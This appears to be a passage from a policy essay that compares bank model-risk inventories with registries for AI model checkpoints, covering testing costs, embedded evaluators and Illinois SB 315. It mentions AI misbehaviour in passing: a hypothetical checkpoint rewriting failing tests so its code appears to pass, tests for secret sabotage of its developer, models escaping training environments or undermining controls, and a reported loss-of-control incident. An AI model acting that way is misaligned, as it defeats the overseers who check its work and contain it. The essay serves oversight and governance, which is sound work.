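McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that a registry could expose trade secrets, such as a model's design, training methods and data sources. Some of that information could also help people build a powerful model without knowing how to make it safe. They proposed asking for as little as possible and keeping the entries confidential. Anthropic has since shown that a company can disclose some information about a model without giving much away. Its August report reveals that Model 2 exists, roughly how capable it is and what staff use it for, but not how the company built it. The Mythos Preview report is redacted, with outside reviewers given more detail than the public.

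Theft is a more serious worry for a company's own registry, which would be more detailed than a government's. If it listed where every copy of the weights was stored, an intruder would know where to look. In July the intruders were already inside OpenAI's network, and The Next Web reports that they read 956 stored secrets. A developer would have to keep the storage locations somewhere its own agents couldn't reach.

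McKernon and colleagues also warned that frequent or detailed updates could slow developers down and discourage them from complying. To reduce the work, they suggested that the registry include only models more capable than those already on the market and that developers review their entries twice a year. They also suggested letting developers group models into families and keep information only on the most capable model for each type of measurement.

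These shortcuts make sense for a government that wants to know how powerful AI is becoming, but they would make the record much less useful after an incident. Under the family rule, Anthropic could have replaced the older Mythos Preview checkpoint in the record with the newer one, which did better on both simulations. If the older checkpoint later caused trouble, investigators would find no entry for it. Under the twice-yearly review, the entry might also have described the older checkpoint for months after Anthropic started using the newer one.

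## Which parts of the bank practice would work for checkpoints?

Most of a bank's inventory entry would work for a checkpoint with little change. An AI developer would also need fields for risks that a mortgage model seldom poses, such as a thief running a stolen copy or an AI model misusing software it can access. Outside inspection is much harder to copy because no US agency has power over AI developers comparable to what examiners have over banks.

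### A mortgage formula beside a checkpoint

The table compares MTG-014, the invented mortgage formula from earlier, with an invented checkpoint called HR-207. An AI developer saved HR-207 at the end of a post-training run, and its researchers use it to write code. The entry is current as of 10 November 2026.

| Item | Mortgage formula | Checkpoint | Does the bank item carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
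| Identifier | MTG-014, version 2.3 | HR-207, plus a hash of the exact files | Unchanged |
| Owner | Head of home lending | Head of research tools | Unchanged |
| Status | In production | In internal use since 3 November; no release planned | Unchanged |
| Restrictions | No loans on rental property; none above 95% of the home's value | 40 named researchers; no customer data; no work on the company's monitoring software | Unchanged |
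| Test dates | Full validation February 2022; next review February 2023 | Hacking tests 30 October; biology tests 2 November; sabotage tests due 24 November | Unchanged |
| Expiry | March 2025 | 31 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| Exceptions | None | Use before the sabotage tests are complete, until 24 November | Unchanged |
| Purpose | Chance that a borrower falls 90 days behind | Writing and testing research code | New meaning |
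| Inputs | Income, debts, credit score, home value | Training data and tasks; standing instructions; files it can read | New meaning |
| Validation | Forecast defaults against actual ones | Results of tests for dangerous skills and unwanted behaviour | New meaning |
| Parent and descendants | Cross-references to other variations | Parent HR-100, through training run 7; compressed copies HR-207a and HR-207b | Needs more detail |
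| Weights | No item | Three copies; addresses in a separate, locked record | Missing |
| Tools and permissions | No item | Runs code in a closed container; reads the code store; no internet access | Missing |
| Safeguards switched off | No item | Refusal of hacking requests | Missing |

The unchanged items concern people and deadlines, so the kind of model matters little. The exceptions line is probably the most useful one here. Forty researchers began using HR-207 before anyone had finished checking whether it would secretly damage its developer's work. Anyone who opens the entry on 25 November can see that the exception has expired and ask whether the tests took place.

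Expiry dates carry over for a slightly different reason. HR-207's weights stay the same, but its users will find better prompts and tools for it, so it may do things in January that it couldn't do in the October tests.

Even identifying a checkpoint takes some care. In November 2026 METR reported on unreleased Anthropic models called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR understood that Anthropic uses different codenames internally. Using separate names is reasonable in a public report, but an employee who wanted to act on METR's findings would need a key matching the public names to the checkpoint files.

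A checkpoint's purpose limits its use less than a formula's does. The mortgage formula can only produce a probability, so its purpose nearly determines how people use it. HR-207 can write code, draft emails and explain chemistry, whichever of these its owner intended. Restrictions on use therefore matter more for a checkpoint than for a formula.

Inputs are also harder to list, since a researcher can type anything. The developer can instead record what shaped the model during training, the standing instructions sent with every user's request, and the files or websites the model can read.

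The items are missing because a formula only produces a number, while a checkpoint can take actions. The same weights are fairly harmless in a chat window but much less so with access to the company's servers. If a second team starts using HR-207 with internet access, that use needs its own permissions line and review, much as the mortgage formula needed separate validation for lending to landlords.

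Suppose that on 12 November a researcher notices HR-207 rewriting failing tests so that its code appears to pass. The owner looks up run 7 to see which training tasks might have rewarded this. The descendants line also lists the two compressed copies, one of which another team runs overnight. Without that line, she might fix the problem in HR-207 and leave the copy running.

### How many entries would one training effort need?

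Suppose HR-207 comes from a training effort that left the developer with 512 saved sets of weights:

- 300 snapshots from pretraining, the last of which is HR-100, the base model
- 200 snapshots from 20 post-training runs, ten from each
- 12 compressed copies, made by rounding the weights of six finished variants in two different ways so that they run more cheaply.

The 20 post-training runs each produced a finished variant. Staff use five, including HR-207, and plan to use three more. They abandoned the other 12 because the results were disappointing.

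Under the 2011 bank rule, a variation of a model got its own entry if it warranted a separate validation. The eight variants that staff use or plan to use clearly qualify. Each had different post-training, which can change a model's skills and behaviour, so a test of one is weak evidence about another. HR-100 needs a ninth entry because all the variants descend from it, and a fault in it could affect them all.

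It is debatable whether the compressed copies need their own entries. A bank might treat rounding as a small adjustment that needs only a quick review. But rounding could weaken a trained behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, and the developer won't know unless someone tests the copy. A cautious developer would list all 12, for a total of 21 entries.

The bank rule would probably leave out the 12 abandoned variants, since nobody plans to use them. I think this is a mistake for AI, because a model in reinforcement learning may already run code and use tools while it trains. If it breaks out of its environment, it can do harm even if the developer planned to discard it. The developer should therefore list these runs too, before they start, with each run's tools and network access, which brings the total to 33.

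Nobody runs the other 479 files, so they don't need owners or tests. A program could automatically record each file's location and training run, and prompt for a full entry if someone later loads the file.

### What the testing would cost

The earlier cost formula for banks gives a rough testing budget for checkpoints, assuming the same ten, five and two weeks of work for high-, moderate- and low-risk models.

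Three of the eight variants, including HR-207, are high-risk because they lack safeguards or can act on important systems. The other five variants and HR-100 are moderate-risk. The compressed copies and abandoned runs are low-risk. For an abandoned run, most of the two weeks would be spent checking that its environment is closed and reading samples of its logs.

The biggest difference from a bank is the time between validations. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express. If the hypothetical developer repeats its whole effort every three months, it validates far more often than the bank in the example, which waits two to five years between validations.

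- High risk: 3 / 0.25 = 12 tests a year at $50,000, or $0.60 million.
- Moderate risk: 6 / 0.25 = 24 tests at $25,000, or $0.60 million.
- Low risk: 24 / 0.25 = 96 tests at $10,000, or $0.96 million.

The total is $2.16 million a year, or about nine full-time testers. That is close to the $2.06 million that the bank with 175 models spent on validation, although the developer has only 33 entries at a time. The next table shows how this total depends on what the developer counts.

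| What gets an entry and a test | Entries per effort | Weeks of testing per effort | Testing cost per year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants that staff use or plan to use, and the base model | 9 | 60 | $1.20m | 5 |
| The same, plus compressed copies | 21 | 84 | $1.68m | 7 |
| The same, plus abandoned runs | 33 | 108 | $2.16m | 9 |
| Every saved file, with two weeks for each extra one | 512 | 1,066 | $21.3m | 93 |

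Real costs would be higher, since AI specialists earn more than most bank validators and large tests use expensive computing power. Ten weeks may also be far too little for a frontier model. But a frontier developer could probably afford several times as much. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. The $2.16 million estimate is about 1% of $200 million, the minimum each company would invest in an average year.

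Time is a more serious constraint. If one specialist needs ten weeks to test a model that the company replaces after 13 weeks, staff can use the tested version for only three weeks. Five specialists might finish in two weeks, if the work can be divided evenly. Two weeks is still a long wait in a company that gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review.

Listing models under development, as the bank guidance recommended, partly solves this problem. Testers who know that run 7 is under way can test its early snapshots and prepare the harder tests, then use the last few days to check whether the final version behaves similarly. If they still can't finish in time, the developer can allow limited use under an exception, as the bank did with its landlord loans. The risk is that every model gets an exception and nobody takes the deadlines seriously.

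### Theft, and harm during training

A bank's formula does harm when someone relies on it for a decision, but a checkpoint can also do harm if someone steals it. If a thief copied the mortgage formula, a competitor might learn something about the bank's pricing, but borrowers would be no worse off. A thief who copied HR-207 could run it without monitoring or the limit to 40 approved researchers, because the restrictions in its entry apply only inside the company.

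This is a good argument against relying on a bank-style list for security. Strong access controls and encryption would do much more to stop a thief. The list helps after a break-in, when the developer has to work out which models the intruder could have reached. The 479 idle files matter here too, because a snapshot from late in pretraining may be nearly as capable as the finished base model. A developer worried mainly about theft should therefore start with the automatic record of files and treat the 33 full entries as an addition.

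Harm during training is easier to fit into the bank approach because outside evaluators already treat training as something to inspect. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work at OpenAI will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' controls and whether any model has tried this during internal use. A registry entry created before a training run starts would give such evaluators a place to begin.

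### Models that change every few weeks

Banks' validation schedule works because their models change slowly. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Validation every two years would be too infrequent to be useful for models that change that fast.

But a checkpoint is in one way easier to track than a bank's model. Its files don't change once the developer has saved them, so its entry stays correct, whereas a fraud detector that refits itself every night can stop matching its description. The OCC's 2021 handbook addressed this problem by suggesting that banks' policies cover how often to validate AI models whose parameters update frequently as new data arrive. An AI developer that changes models every month mostly needs to add entries, and software can fill in many of their fields.

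Names cause more trouble than files because staff may use a tool labelled "research assistant" for a year while engineers switch it from one checkpoint to another. The tool's entry has to identify the exact files, and each switch should trigger a review of the tool's uses. Because models change so quickly, it makes more sense to review an entry when someone changes the weights, tools or safeguards than on fixed dates.

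### Tests that nobody has settled

AI testers have no method as reliable as checking a mortgage formula against the number of defaults. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, called testing more complex systems "a mess" because each added part brings new sources of variation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the AI companies themselves consider the science of testing far from sufficient.

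The testers also rely on AI. After the Hugging Face incident, researchers had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' outputs were often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

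Bank validation is less settled than this contrast suggests. A model of losses in a severe recession may go ten years without a real test. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted in their April 2026 guidance that serious model risk can remain even after rigorous validation. They wrote that the quality of a validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on how the bank organizes its staff. They also suggested that, for some models, measuring how the model reaches its results may be more practical than assessing its theory. The research company Goodfire plans similar work at OpenAI, where its staff will study the insides of models during training.

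When tests are weak, an entry should describe them carefully. "Fit for purpose", the result in the mortgage entry, would be misleading for HR-207. Its entry should name the tests, the exact checkpoint tested and the important questions left untested. A reader would then know, for example, that the hacking tests ran on a closed network with a limited budget, and could ask for new ones if the model got internet access. Recording only "passed" could do more harm than leaving the result blank, because a blank at least prompts people to ask about the tests.

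### The agencies' own exclusion

Critics of the comparison can also point out that bank regulators' 2026 guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI. If supervisors with 15 years of experience consider their approach unsuitable for a bank's chatbot, it seems odd to recommend it to the chatbot's developer.

The exclusion is a stronger argument against copying bank validation than against keeping a list, because the same agencies have since asked banks for much of what a list would contain. In October 2026, Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC were questioning large, mid-size and smaller banks about AI agents. The agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, how staff monitor and approve agents' actions, whether banks can audit agents' decisions, and how they would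 shut an agent down. These questions match the rows missing from the mortgage formula's entry, especially tools and permissions.

Euro area supervisors went further, according to one of Reuters' sources. They asked banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them, and they found significant gaps at some firms. The US agencies were still gathering information and hadn't told banks what to do. So the regulators who left generative AI out of the guidance seem to want records of it, but they haven't settled on a format.

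### Who can check from outside?

Bank examiners don't need an invitation to inspect a bank. AI developers face three newer kinds of check.

| | Bank examination | Embedded evaluators | White House accord | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Contract with the developer | Voluntary promise by six companies | State law |
| What outsiders can see | Nearly any record they ask for | What the developer agrees to show | Not specified | What they need to judge compliance and internal controls |
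| If they find a fault | Required correction if serious; sometimes an order or fine | Publicity and pressure from the board | No legal penalty | Possible fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing before a formal order | A report, with redactions | Not specified | A summary and a redacted report |
| Position in early December 2026 | Running, with a higher bar for OCC and FDIC findings | OpenAI's first pilots under way or starting; Anthropic has named its first evaluator | External auditors due by 31 December | Law starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 |

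The pledges to embed evaluators date from September 2026. Anthropic promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On 18 September it named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as the first. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

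Control over publication is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

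OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched Anthropic's pledge with a promise of "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. The terms are narrower than the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. Transluce said this was not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, which it expects to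 deepen over time.

The terms bar Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which only insiders know about. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings.

The other term concerns which models assessors can see. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's plan to give Apollo access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". Transluce can ask for more access and has promised to report what OpenAI refused, but it can only ask for models it knows about. If OpenAI left a worrying checkpoint out of its selection, the assessors might never find out that it existed. Assessors who see only a selection can't search for unlisted models the way a bank's auditor can.

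To investigate the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact. Bank examiners have less reason to worry about this because they don't need the bank's invitation.

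Voluntary access can still be valuable. METR's study of Anthropic's research used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, and it included the scores of unreleased models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies provide access and computing credits. Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the full details would help others speed up. Even so, the public learned more about Anthropic's unreleased models from this report than it usually learns about a bank's models from an examination.

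Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord six companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary and, according to Reuters, didn't specify how the independent reviews should work. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. A board committee should also aim to meet by then to review compliance. The controls should keep models from reaching digital systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could hardly test this without knowing which models are running and what they can access, so the accord gives companies a practical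 reason to build a registry, though nothing obliges them to.

Courts could also force a company to disclose documents that no evaluator has seen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. But lawsuits may also make developers reluctant to fill in a "known issues" line that could be used against them in court.

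Illinois has gone furthest towards the bank system. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 7 July 2026. The Act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to have an annual independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

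Unlike a bank examiner, the auditor is chosen and hired by the developer, though it must have no financial interest in the company, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. The auditor also cannot enforce the Act, which only the state's attorney general can do. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the companies that build the strongest models.

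The Act could still lead to checkpoint registries indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists risks from the internal use of frontier models among the subjects the framework must cover. Auditors check whether the company follows its framework and whether its internal controls work, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which was written before the governor signed the bill. If a developer's framework promised a complete list of internally used checkpoints, an auditor would have to test that promise every year. If it promised only to manage internal risks in general, the auditor might accept a much shorter list. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so they will largely decide how closely the audits look at their checkpoints.
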